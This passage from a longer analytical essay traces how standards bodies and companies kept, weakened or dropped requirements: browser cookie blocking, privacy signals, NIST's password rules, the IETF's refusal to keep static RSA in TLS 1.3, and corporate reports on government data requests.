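Some browser makers later voluntarily did roughly what the 1997 text had required. Apple began blocking all third-party cookies by default in Safari in March 2020. Mozilla started blocking cookies from known trackers by default in Firefox in 2019, and in 2022 it turned on a broader protection by default on desktop computers, which gives each site its own store of cookies. An advertising company can still set a cookie on a news site but cannot read it when the same person visits a shoe shop's site.

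Google announced in January 2020 that it would phase out third-party cookies in Chrome, the most widely used browser, within two years. It planned to replace them with tools for targeting and measuring advertisements without tracking individuals across sites. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority worried that this would strengthen Google's advertising business, because Google could still collect data through its own popular services while its rivals lost their main source of it. In 2022 the authority accepted binding commitments from Google on how it would make the change.

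Google postponed the phase-out several times. In January 2024 it restricted third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users as a test, but in July it dropped the phase-out and proposed to let users choose instead. In April 2025 it also abandoned plans for a new prompt and kept Chrome's existing settings, which allow them in ordinary browsing. Later that year it retired most of the replacement tools.

Kristol's commercial explanation still fits fairly well, because Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, while Google earns most of its money from advertising. But the competition authority's concern was serious, and it would have applied even if Google's motives had been entirely good, because a privacy default can damage competitors when the company setting it also sells advertising.

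The browsers' different policies create problems for people who build websites. *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies*, a discussion draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), another standards body, notes that browsers differ even in which requests they count as cross-site. Its two editors, both from Google, wrote it when Chrome was still due to phase out third-party cookies. The draft also says that common forms of blocking protect privacy better than security. For example, a frame from another site may still be able to send requests to the site of the page that contains it, with the user's login cookies attached, and so exploit weaknesses there.

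The IETF has strengthened its text a little in response. In December 2025 its steering group approved a successor to RFC 6265, Bingler's *Cookies* (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). *Cookies* recommends that browsers adopt a policy on third-party cookies "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit", but it does not require any particular approach. It also recommends capping a cookie's lifetime at 400 days.

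In IETF usage, "recommended" means the same as "should", so the new text is stronger than the 2011 version but weaker than the 1997 and 2000 versions. The reference to compatibility weakens it further. Google could argue that too many sites depend on third-party cookies for Chrome to block them, and the text includes no test of whether that is true.

The steering group reported broad participation, especially from implementers, and no particularly rough decisions. The working group had achieved this by requiring every major change to win consensus as a separate draft before going into the main text. The process was much calmer than in 1997, but the working group was also asking much less of the browser makers. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a draft of the next version edited by employees of Apple and Google, keeps the recommendation on third-party cookies word for word. It also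 keeps a passage saying that it is too early to declare consensus on a specific mechanism, and that future versions might turn browsers' experiments into firmer rules.

### Two privacy signals, with and without a law

Browsers can also try to limit tracking by asking sites to stop. From 2011 the main browsers began to offer Do Not Track, a setting that sent this request with everything the browser fetched. Sites could ignore it, and most did. When Microsoft turned it on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer in 2012, advertising groups that had accepted defaults allowing tracking refused to honour it, arguing that users had not made the choice themselves.

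A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal, but not to obey it. The W3C working group trying to standardise the signal closed in January 2019 without finishing, because too few companies had adopted it.

Global Privacy Control, which privacy researchers, publishers and several browser makers launched in 2020, works in almost the same way, by having the browser send a short signal with each request. But California's privacy rules require the businesses they cover to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored these signals. Colorado and several other states also require businesses to honour them.

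These laws protect only residents of those states, and they restrict the sale and sharing of data more than its collection. People also have to find a browser or extension that sends the signal. A California law signed in October 2025 will require browser makers to include a setting that sends it from January 2027. The law does not require them to turn the setting on, so many Californians may never use it, for the reason Merriman gave in 1997.

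## Password rules in the US digital identity guidelines

Browser makers ignored the IETF's cookie rule for fourteen years, whereas many organisations kept following NIST's old password advice after NIST had changed it. Organisations widely required people to mix capitals, digits and symbols and to choose a new password every few months. NIST's guidelines had encouraged both practices based on very little data.

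### A limit on lucky guesses

In December 2003 the White House budget office told federal agencies to sort their online services into four levels, according to how sure an agency needed to be of a user's identity. It asked NIST to work out the technology for each level, as NIST (2004) explained in a bulletin. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Special Publication 800-63), published in June 2004, allowed a password alone only at the two lower levels.

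The guideline's main "shall" requirement on password strength limited an attacker who knew only the username to a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password over its lifetime at Level 1, and 1 in 16,384 at Level 2. This was a performance requirement of the kind that ISO and IEC recommend, so designers could choose how to meet it. The guideline did not require symbols or regular password changes.

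They did need some idea of how hard their users' passwords were to guess, so an appendix explained how to estimate this in bits. A password with 30 bits is as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2³⁰ possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Eight random keyboard characters have about 52 bits. People don't choose at random, so NIST started from experiments by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. It then counted:

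- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits for each of the next seven
- 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that
- 6 bits if the system required both capitals and non-letters
- up to 6 bits if the system rejected passwords found in a large dictionary

One of NIST's examples was a system that required passwords of at least eight characters, with a mix of character types, and checked them against a dictionary. The eight characters count for 4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits, and the mixed-character rule and dictionary check add 12, for a total of 30 bits, or about a billion possibilities. To stay within the Level 2 odds, the system can allow 2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶ wrong guesses, or 65,536. If it locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses and makes users change their passwords every two years, an attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses, well under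 the limit.

Mixed characters were supposed to increase the number of possible passwords, and regular changes were supposed to limit the number of guesses an attacker could make at each one. But the changes hardly mattered in NIST's own example, where an attacker making six guesses a day would need almost thirty years to make 65,536 guesses. Reilly (*Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, 2017) reported that the appendix recommended a change every 90 days, but the appendix's worked examples use two years and ten years.

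Agencies and companies still based their own policies on the document. Most could not measure how likely an attacker was to guess a password, so copying the password features that earned bits of entropy was probably the easiest way to look compliant.

### "Monkey1!"

A user who wants the password "monkey" but must use eight characters with a capital, a digit and a symbol may well choose "Monkey1!". NIST counts this as one of a billion possibilities, but an attacker who tried 4,000 common six-letter words and names, each capitalised and followed by "1!", could find it within the 4,380 guesses that the example allows.

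A strict dictionary check would reject "Monkey1!" because it is a simple variation on an ordinary word, but the protection then comes from the check, and the symbols add very little. NIST also left the details of the check to each system's designers.

NIST anticipated much of this in the appendix, predicting that people would put the capital first and the punctuation last, and warning that rules forcing passwords to look random would lead people to write them down. It called the whole method a "very rough rule of thumb" and admitted that it had little data on the passwords people chose. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, William Burr, the appendix's main author, had looked for such data and found none, and was under pressure to finish. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret."

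### Two studies from 2010

The missing data eventually came from hackers, one of whom stole more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of social network applications, and posted them online. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used the RockYou passwords to test NIST's estimate in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*. They ranked five million of the passwords by popularity and tried the most popular first against a separate set of a million.

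For passwords of at least eight characters with no other rules, NIST's method gives 18 bits of entropy, which permits 256 guesses at Level 1. Those guesses cracked 6.04% of the passwords, about sixty times the 0.097% that Level 1 allowed. Banning the 50,000 most common passwords sharply reduced the share cracked, but the permitted guesses still cracked 0.85% of passwords of at least seven characters, almost nine times the limit.

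The leaked passwords also showed why mixed characters helped less than NIST had assumed. Among passwords of seven or more characters that contained digits, 64% had them all at the end. Among seven-letter strings that contained capitals, 89% were either entirely in capitals or had only the first letter capitalised. Symbols varied more and slowed the attack, although people who add a symbol unprompted may choose better passwords anyway.

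RockYou's users had not all followed the same password policy, so the researchers simulated policies by filtering the list. People may also take more care with a work or bank password than a social network login. But somewhat better habits would probably not close a sixtyfold gap.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010), presented at the same conference in Chicago in October 2010, tested regular password changes. Such changes should also lock out anyone who has already stolen a password, a purpose that NIST's arithmetic did not cover. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users choose a new password every three months. They unscrambled as many as they could and analysed the 7,752 accounts where they had at least one old password and a later one to look for.

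Their program started from the old password and tried small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol or moving the digits to the front. It learned from four-fifths of the accounts which changes to try first, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

An attacker with a scrambled copy of the new password could work it out for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. An attacker guessing on the live login page could get into 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average. If a user had made this kind of small change before, the 41% figure rose to 63%.

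The sample left out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly ones whose passwords the researchers could not crack at all. If all of those had resisted, the 41% would fall to about 31%. Expiry therefore still locked out many intruders. The researchers had no comparison group without forced changes, so they could not tell whether the changes made people choose weaker passwords in the first place. Earlier interview and questionnaire studies had suggested that they did.

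One possible replacement was a policy that required only a long password. Kelley (2012) compared it with other password policies and found that it resisted guessing very well. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) later reviewed a body of research that questioned the standard advice.

### From "should not" to "shall not"

NIST took years to act on this research. It published a revision in December 2011, and Morgan (2011) told a mailing list in *Password scheme design tool* that the document had grown from 54 pages to 109 and that its appendix still had "a lot of material about password entropy", meaning the estimate in bits. Burr, Dodson and colleagues produced another edition in August 2013, but NIST did not change direction until June 2017.

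The British government had already published similar advice in 2015, and the blog Bentham's Gaze noted that NIST's rewrite largely followed it. NIST usability researchers and Jim Fenton, who had reviewed the 2013 edition from outside, helped write *Special Publication 800-63B* (2017), the volume that covers passwords. So did Burr, who regretted the earlier advice that it replaced.

| | 2004 | 2017 | 2025 |
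|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed character types | Optional, earned 6 bits | Should not require | Shall not require |
| Periodic changes | Optional, used in examples | Should not require | Shall not require |
| Minimum length | None fixed, but length earned bits | 8 characters | 15 if the password is the only check, otherwise 8 |
| Check against common or stolen passwords | Optional, earned up to 6 bits | Shall check | Shall check |

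The 2017 edition also required systems to limit wrong guesses and to force a change when there was evidence that a password had been compromised. In its answers to common questions about *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, NIST gave much the same reason for ending routine changes as the 2010 study did, which was that attackers can apply the same small alterations that users do. NIST wanted to put the burden on the organisation running the login system "rather than the subscriber, to the maximum extent possible" (*Authenticators and Verifiers*).

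In 2017, NIST wrote that systems "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)". NIST (2025) approved revision 4 of the guidelines in May 2025. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* says that systems "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". The sentence on requiring mixed character types also changed from "should not" to "shall not". A system that imposes either requirement can no longer claim to conform.

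NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to revision 4, gives the reason for the ban on mixed-character rules. Under such rules, a user who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" instead. NIST says the rules have a smaller benefit than people first thought and place a severe burden on users.

NIST's *Change Log* for revision 4 lists the longer minimum length but not the change from "should not" to "shall not", which made the text stricter. This is what Zhu calls a silent revision, a material change that an organisation leaves out of its own account. However, NIST had published the wording in draft, and Dark Reading's *NIST drops password complexity mandatory reset rules* pointed out the change in September 2024.

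### Why the old rules survived

SC Magazine's *Shift in password strategy from NIST* reported that security staff resisted the new advice while the 2017 edition was still a draft. VACB Community Banker (2019) warned bankers not to celebrate, because the guidelines only recommended against forced password changes and mixed-character rules.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, also continued to require password changes every 90 days. Its 2022 version applies this rule only to accounts protected by a password alone, and allows continuous monitoring of the account's security instead. It still requires passwords to contain both letters and digits.

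In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended making passwords expire. He asked NIST to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", but the final text does not include it.

Auditors had a practical reason to like the old rules, because checking a 90-day setting takes a minute and judging how good a list of banned passwords is takes much longer. Security managers may also have feared being blamed for a breach after they relaxed a rule, while nobody would blame them for the time their colleagues spent inventing new passwords. The guidelines are also voluntary outside government, so a private company can usually ignore even a "shall not".

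### Telling correction from erosion

When a requirement is removed from a standard, NIST's reversal suggests asking whether there was evidence that it didn't work, or did too little to justify the burden it imposed. It also suggests asking whether the standards body adopted a replacement at the same time to address the same danger.

The password rules meet both criteria. The evidence came from large sets of real passwords, and the researchers had no obvious commercial interest in the result. The 2017 edition advised against the old rules and made the check against common and stolen passwords compulsory. This check gave the organisations that run login systems more work, so NIST was probably not simply giving in to them.

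The Common Criteria countries' move to fixed tests in 2014 passes less clearly, because the new tests covered less than the old evaluations were meant to cover. The removal of the cookie rule in 2011 fails, because browser makers had never properly tried the rule and the new text let them decide what to do.

A failure doesn't prove that removing a requirement did harm. The cookie rule, for example, already had no practical effect when it was removed. If an organisation says that a requirement it was bound by was badly designed, as some AI developers have said of their early commitments, it needs to support that claim with evidence that others can check.

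Such evidence is much easier to find for password rules than for rules against rare disasters. People choose bad passwords every day, and researchers could count millions of them, but decades may pass before anyone learns whether a rule against a rare disaster works.

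## TLS 1.3 and the banks' request to keep older encryption

In 2014 an IETF working group decided to remove an old form of encryption from TLS, one of the internet's main security standards. Two and a half years later a US financial industry body asked the group to delay the removal, because banks used the old form to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The IETF refused, and the browser makers supported the stricter text, which they had not done with the cookie rule.

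Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, and much of the traffic between computers inside large companies. At the start of a connection, the browser checks that it has reached the right server, and the two sides agree on a session key, a secret number they use to encrypt everything that follows. The dispute was about how the two sides agree on this key.

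### Two ways to agree on a key

Every server has a long-term pair of keys. It publishes the public key in its certificate and keeps the private key to itself. In the older method, static RSA, the exchange goes like this:

1. The browser and server send each other random numbers that anyone can read, and the server sends its certificate.
2. The browser makes up a secret number, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it.
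3. The server decrypts the secret number with its private key.
4. Both sides calculate the session key from the secret number and the two random ones.

An eavesdropper can record all of this but can't read the traffic. However, anyone who later gets the private key can repeat step 3 on the recording and work out the session key. The server uses the same private key for every connection, so one theft exposes all the recordings.

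The newer method is ephemeral Diffie-Hellman. Real systems use enormous numbers or a related technique based on elliptic curves, but small numbers show how it works:

1. The two sides publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. The browser picks a secret number, say 3. It calculates 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
3. The server picks its own secret, say 7. It calculates 5⁷ = 78,125 and sends the remainder, 17, with a signature made with its long-term private key to prove who sent it.
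4. The browser calculates 17³ and the server calculates 10⁷. Both get a remainder of 14 and derive the session key from it.
5. Both sides delete their secrets when they no longer need them.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17, but could not work out the secrets from them if the numbers were as large as those used in practice. The server uses its long-term key only for signing, so someone who steals the key later could impersonate the server but could not read old recorded traffic. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, allowed both methods.

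### The working group drops static RSA

At a meeting in London on 4 March 2014, the chairs of the IETF's TLS working group asked whether to remove static RSA from the next version, TLS 1.3. Participants answered by humming for the option they preferred, as is common at the IETF. The IETF's minutes (2014) record a "large amount" of humming for removal and none for keeping it. One participant worried about very small devices, but the minutes don't record anyone mentioning data centres.

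The chairs then asked the mailing list for objections. Salowey (2014), in *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3*, listed the reasons for removal. Static RSA lacked forward secrecy, only the browser contributed to the secret, and RSA was weakening over time. Having one fewer method would also make the protocol's security easier to analyse. He confirmed the decision on 26 April.

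In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed how much internet traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. Threatpost's *TLS 1.3 Working Group Has Consensus to Deprecate RSA Key Transport* connected the removal of RSA key transport to such surveillance. An agency that stores traffic in bulk has good reason to steal private keys later, but forward secrecy prevents it from using those keys to read the stored traffic.

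### The banks' case

On 22 September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of the Financial Services Roundtable, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. He asked the group to delay its last call for comments until it had adopted a workable solution for firms that needed to decrypt their own traffic.

These firms gave copies of their servers' private keys to monitoring devices, which decrypted a copy of the traffic without touching the original. This is called out-of-band decryption. With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, the private keys would no longer decrypt the traffic.

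Steve Fenter, who spoke for a group of data centre operators, set out the argument most fully in *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption* (Fenter, 2018). Tools that detect fraud, malware and intruders read decrypted traffic at many points in banks' networks. Engineers also needed decrypted traffic to find faults. A customer's transaction might pass through firewalls, web servers, several layers of other software and a mainframe, and the network addresses could change at each stage, so an engineer following one failed payment had to search inside the messages for something like a session number. Some applications reported success in the message header and put the error in the body.

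The banks were also legally required to keep readable records of what certain employees, such as brokers, wrote in emails and chat messages. US rules required national banks to monitor and report insider abuse, and the payment card standard required intrusion detection around systems holding card data. Kennedy (2016) pointed out in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that a bank would still be liable for a missing record even if it sacked the employee who got round its controls.

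Kennedy and Fenter had an objection to each of the usual alternatives:

| Alternative | The banks' objection |
|---|---|
| Monitor on each computer | Thousands of machines need working software, and a dishonest employee may control the one that matters |
| Save each session key | A busy server creates too many, and nobody knows in advance which one an investigator will need |
| Decrypt and re-encrypt at devices along the route | Each device adds 1–3 milliseconds, costs can reach millions of dollars, and a failure stops the traffic |
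| Stay on TLS 1.2 | Software makers or regulators will eventually force an upgrade |

The objection about dishonest employees and the argument about finding faults in a network that a bank has built up over decades are both strong. The regulatory argument is weaker. Fenter cited rules that required records, monitoring or intrusion detection, but he did not show that any of them required static RSA. The banks had chosen static RSA as a cheap way to comply and were asking the IETF to preserve it.

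### From "no" to a "visibility" option

The first replies were blunt. A participant who signed himself Kenny (2016) answered "no", because "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that BITS was "a bit late to the party", since the text was on its fifteenth draft and had dropped static RSA about a dozen drafts earlier. Hannes (2016) suggested that the banks rethink a design that "wasn't necessarily sound to begin with". Rich Salz noted in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that anyone could have taken part by joining a mailing list. Kennedy replied that two security requirements conflicted and that the group's decisions affected private networks as well as the public internet.

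Others took the banks' side. Michael Ackermann, who did not work in banking, wrote in the same discussion that his organisation had spent millions on similar monitoring because it had learned "the hard way" that the monitoring was necessary. Someone asked him whether Akamai, Cloudflare and Google "magically" had no such problems. Fenter later answered that large internet companies often had simpler data centres and did not necessarily encrypt everything inside them.

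The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk suggested that if forward secrecy was the problem, the banks could simply not use it. Within six weeks Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had turned this into a proposal, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, 2016). The server would keep the same secret for all its connections and give monitoring devices a copy. In the example above, a device with the server's secret, 7, could take the browser's 10 from the recording and calculate 14. The browser would need no changes. By November, Fenter and Witty (2016) were telling the group in *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* that they no longer wanted static RSA back.

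Green, Fenter, Russ Housley and NIST's Tim Polk presented a revised version in Prague in July 2017. In *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (Fenter, Green and colleagues, 2017), they called it harm reduction, since firms might otherwise refuse to adopt TLS 1.3 or do something worse. They also argued that it did not breach the IETF's policy against wiretapping, because the server's operator knew about the monitoring. That was correct under the policy's definition, but the person at the other end of the connection might not know.

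The main objection was that no technical measure could confine the method to data centres. A public website could use it too, which would let someone read its visitors' traffic. *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal post on the IETF's blog, reported this concern and judged the proposal unlikely to go further. It also noted that companies could deploy the method without the IETF's approval. Housley (2017) reports that participants were evenly split when the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on data centre visibility at all.

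Housley then wrote a version that required consent from both sides, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018). The client (a browser or any other program that opens a connection) would agree by including an empty field in its first message. The server would attach the session's secrets to its reply, encrypted so that only holders of a monitoring key could read them. Holders of the key could read the session but not impersonate the server.

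Farrell (2018), in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted*, objected to giving the subject any more meeting time and called the word "visibility" a euphemism. The group still discussed the draft in London on 19 March 2018. According to the IETF's minutes (2018), its supporters conceded that the server's side could pass the keys to more than one party. Ted Lemon warned that governments might force operators to hand keys over. Daniel Kahn Gillmor asked how a client could know who was listening. The draft also lacked the formal security analysis that TLS 1.3 had gone through, and one participant asked what the point was if browsers would not implement it. The chairs called another hum and found "no consensus to adopt".

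When the group heard two days later that the IETF had approved TLS 1.3, its minutes (2018) recorded that "the crowd rejoices". IP-Watch (2018) reported that BITS issued a press release complaining of "privacy for crooks". The IETF published the standard as RFC 8446 in August 2018, without static RSA or a visibility option.

### Why the request failed

BITS wrote to the working group 29 months after the group had confirmed its decision to remove static RSA. By then static RSA was out of the draft, so the banks needed consensus to put something back, and they did not get it in Prague, where the room split evenly. The same split in 2014 would probably have blocked the removal. Bank engineers could have objected then, but they had little reason to follow years of discussion about a protocol they only used.

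Lateness cannot fully explain why the banks' request failed, because the advertising networks were also late to the cookie dispute. Unlike the networks, the banks lacked allies among the browser makers, and the change they opposed also had technical advantages unrelated to surveillance.

Browser makers had already put a lot of work into TLS 1.3, which also made connections faster and did not threaten anyone's advertising income. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, had switched on a draft version in September 2016, the same month BITS made its request. In November 2017 the group looked at measurements from Chrome and agreed to changes that would let TLS 1.3 connections pass through older network equipment (IETF, 2017).

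Refusing the banks' request also caused less immediate harm than their warnings suggested. TLS 1.2 still allowed static RSA, so banks could keep using it internally while they looked for another method.

### A second standard, from ETSI

The banks' supporters had more success at ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications. In October 2018 it released a specification called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, which it described in a press release as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, BITS had taken the idea to ETSI after the IETF turned it down.

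The ETSI text, which Belyavsky (2018) quoted in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, followed TLS 1.3's key exchange, except that the server used a fixed Diffie-Hellman key and its certificate included a notice of this. The notice was an improvement on Green's proposal, at least for software that checked for it. But an ordinary TLS 1.3 client could connect without recognizing the notice, leaving its user unaware that the key was fixed.

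The IETF's two security area directors complained in December, writing that the fixed key made eTLS "a qualitatively different protocol" and that ETSI had earlier indicated it would not use the name TLS (IETF, 2018). ETSI (2019) defended its members' needs but agreed to rename the protocol Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). It published a version under the new name the following August (ETSI, 2019).

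Other critics went further. In *TLS clients reject static DH*, Gillmor (2018) wrote that ETSI had addressed none of the concerns from the IETF debate, and proposed that clients refuse to connect to servers using the method. Farrell (2018) accused ETSI of picking up "cast-off proposals" and being open to capture by industry. The EFF suggested that ETS stood for "Extra Terrible Security" and argued that banks could instead log data on their own servers, leaving out passwords and other sensitive details. In February 2019, the lack of forward secrecy in ETS was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-9191, rated "medium" in severity (INCIBE, 2019). The entry was a little unfair, because ETSI had stated the weakness openly, but a bank's security team would still find it awkward to explain to an auditor.

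### Monitoring after TLS 1.3

The EFF also reported that ETSI's supporters had asked NIST to delay its new TLS guidelines and recommend eTLS. NIST instead told federal agencies in 2019 to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024. But it had announced a project on the monitoring problem at the Prague meeting, and in 2021 it published a draft plan, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (Polk, Souppaya and Barker, 2021). The resulting guide, Special Publication 1800-37, demonstrates several ways to monitor traffic inside an organisation. A server can export its session keys to a monitoring system, a device can decrypt and re-encrypt traffic along the route, or servers can share Diffie-Hellman keys that they replace after a limited time.

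The last of these is close to Green's earlier proposal. The banks therefore got much of the practical help they wanted, but not in the standard itself, where it would have affected every browser and website.

Meanwhile, TLS 1.3 spread widely. By mid-2025, about three-quarters of the popular websites that the security company Qualys regularly surveys supported it. Such surveys cover only public sites, so they don't measure how many banks still run TLS 1.2 internally.

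Opponents who lose in one standards body can get a text published by another, and ETSI published one within seven months of the London vote. But the banks could already deploy a fixed key. They needed to give software makers a reason to support it, and Fenter and Witty had told the working group in 2016 that vendors would need an IETF standard. ETSI did not have the IETF's reputation, and it lost the right to use the TLS name. There is little public sign that its standard, ETS, was widely adopted. A move to another body would be more dangerous if a law or a large buyer backed that body's standards.

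## Company reports on government requests for user data

Since 2010, technology and telephone companies have published counts of government requests for information about their users. Most of these transparency reports are voluntary, so a company can drop a figure, skip a year or stop altogether. Companies have done all three, although most that began reporting still do.

### What a report contains

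Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reported these figures for the United States for the first half of 2024:

| Requests received | Accounts specified | Share of requests that yielded some or all information |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 189 | 84.68% |

The percentage equals 94 of the 111 requests. Seven other countries made eight requests in total, and Automattic gave them no data. The company also reports that 44% of requests were search warrants, 41% were subpoenas and 13% were emergency requests. In the United States, a search warrant needs a judge's approval but a subpoena often does not, so this breakdown gives some idea of how much outside scrutiny the requests received.

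In an entry like this, "some or all information" could mean one email address or everything in an account. The authorities named 189 accounts, and the table doesn't show how many of them Automattic handed over data from.

US law generally lets companies publish figures for national security requests only in ranges. Anthropic, an AI developer, gives exact numbers for ordinary requests in its *Government Requests Report*. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 requests for data such as names and email addresses, covering 55 accounts, and provided data in response to seven. For national security requests in 2024, the report gives only the range 0–99, so readers can't tell whether there were any.

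### Google goes first

On 20 April 2010 Google launched a "Government Requests" tool, which showed how many demands for user data and for removal of content came from each country's government. *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (The Next Web, 2010) reported that US authorities had made 3,580 requests for user data in the second half of 2009. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been asking companies for such figures for years, according to *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments* (Ozer, 2010).

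Google (2010) said it was publishing figures on government requests because it believed that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship", and it hoped other companies would follow. It had already agreed to principles on privacy and free expression as a member of the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, rights organisations, investors and academics. The first release did not show how often Google complied with requests for user data, because the company had not yet found a useful way to present this.

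In *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*, the ACLU welcomed the tool but argued that Congress should require such disclosure. Congress didn't, so American companies remained free to decide whether to disclose.

Google expanded the tool that September and renamed it the Transparency Report (*Google Transparency Report launched*, 2010), so some histories date the first report to then. By November 2012 Google had released figures six times. Chou (2012) wrote in *Transparency Report* that government demands for user data had risen steadily since the launch.

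### The spread after Snowden

Ballard and Parsons (2022), in *Mixed traditions*, put the number of technology companies publishing reports at two in 2012 and 71 in 2020. They took these counts from Access Now, a digital rights group that has kept a list of reports since 2014. Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025) now covers 85 companies and gives a date for each one's first report:

| Year of first report | Companies |
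|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 2 |
| 2013 | 7 |
| 2014 | 24 |
| 2015 | 23 |
| 2016–2018 | 10 |
| 2019–2021 | 18 |
| 2022–2024 | 1 |

Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance began in June 2013. Four of the seven companies that published their first reports that year, including Microsoft and Dropbox, had done so by then, so the practice was already starting to spread. But more than half of the companies in the index began reporting in the following two years, including the largest American telephone companies, which had been much less willing than internet companies to take a public position on surveillance.

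Several groups were pushing companies to publish these reports. The EFF began rating companies' transparency in 2013 in its annual *Who Has Your Back?* reports, and users from around the world wrote to the EFF with questions about privacy policies, as Nextgov's *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard* reported. Investors had an interest too. Peter Micek, Access Now's general counsel, told Nextgov that a report showed them a company was "not going to get blindsided by what they've been handing over". In Canada, the internet provider TekSavvy published its first figures in an open letter answering critics, including Parsons.

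Companies also wanted to show some independence from the state. Snowden's documents had raised the suspicion that large American firms were giving the NSA whatever it wanted, and a report let a company show that governments had to request data and sometimes received none. The reports were also good advertising for sellers of private email or encrypted storage, such as ProtonMail and SpiderOak.

*Transparency reports as CSR reports* (Reid, Ringel and Pendleton, 2024) analysed 88 companies' reports containing data for 2021. Most of the companies presented themselves as protectors of users' data and described reporting as a way to express their values. The researchers suggest that smaller companies may have used reports to show that they followed norms set by the market leaders. The study coded the companies' wording, so it is better evidence of how they wanted to look than of why they reported.

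### Slower growth and missed years

In 2019 Access Now's *Going dark* warned that the rate of growth in the number of reporting companies had been falling since 2013. The percentage rate did fall, as it was bound to when the count started at two companies. The number of companies reporting for the first time each year stayed high until 2015, then dropped to five in 2016.

Growth slowed partly because the companies most exposed to public anger about surveillance were already publishing reports. Others felt little pressure to start. The payments company Stripe endorsed transparency reports in 2012 and said in 2018 that it would publish one soon, but had not done so when Nextgov asked in 2019.

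Access Now also reported that only 12 of 70 companies had published a report every year since their first. It contradicted this figure elsewhere on the same page, writing that 11 of the 70 (15.71%) had failed to report every year, which would mean that 59 had done so. The count of 12 is preferable because Access Now presented it as a main finding, but it may overstate the gaps.

The index now lists the years each company's data covers, and by that measure most companies that had started reporting by 2018 had no gaps up to then. A company can miss a report and publish the missing data later. For example, Ballard and Parsons found that Vodafone had not issued its disclosure statement since 2015, but the index now lists Vodafone data for every year from 2013 to 2024. Because of the delay, people who wanted to challenge a surveillance practice while it was going on did not have the figures.

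Ballard and Parsons studied 13 telephone and internet companies in Canada, Britain and the United States and found that five did not publish reports regularly. BT left a four-year gap between reports. British companies favoured long explanations of surveillance law, which the researchers thought were a poor basis for regular reports because the law changed slowly and each new edition would repeat the last.

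### Thinner reports

A company can also keep publishing on schedule but disclose less. In 2019 Amazon stopped reporting how many court orders it received to remove users' content, according to Nextgov. The previous year's report had listed zero such orders, so readers lost little at first, but they could not tell from later reports without that figure whether Amazon had received any.

Ndiwalana writes in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* that the first report from MTN, a South African telephone company, included figures showing that Iran made by far the most government demands for user data. MTN later replaced the report with a version without those figures. It owns 49% of its Iranian subsidiary and argues that a minority stake gives it no influence over management. That might excuse MTN from responsibility for how the subsidiary answers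 the demands, but it doesn't explain why MTN could publish the figures at first but not later.

Some reports gave little detail from the start. The Canadian providers Shaw and Videotron gave their numbers in bands such as 0–100. They cited voluntary government guidelines that allowed this, but did not adopt the guidelines in full. Ballard and Parsons criticised them for giving "the illusion of transparency". The criticism seems fair, since a company that had received no requests could have published the same band.

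### Companies that stopped

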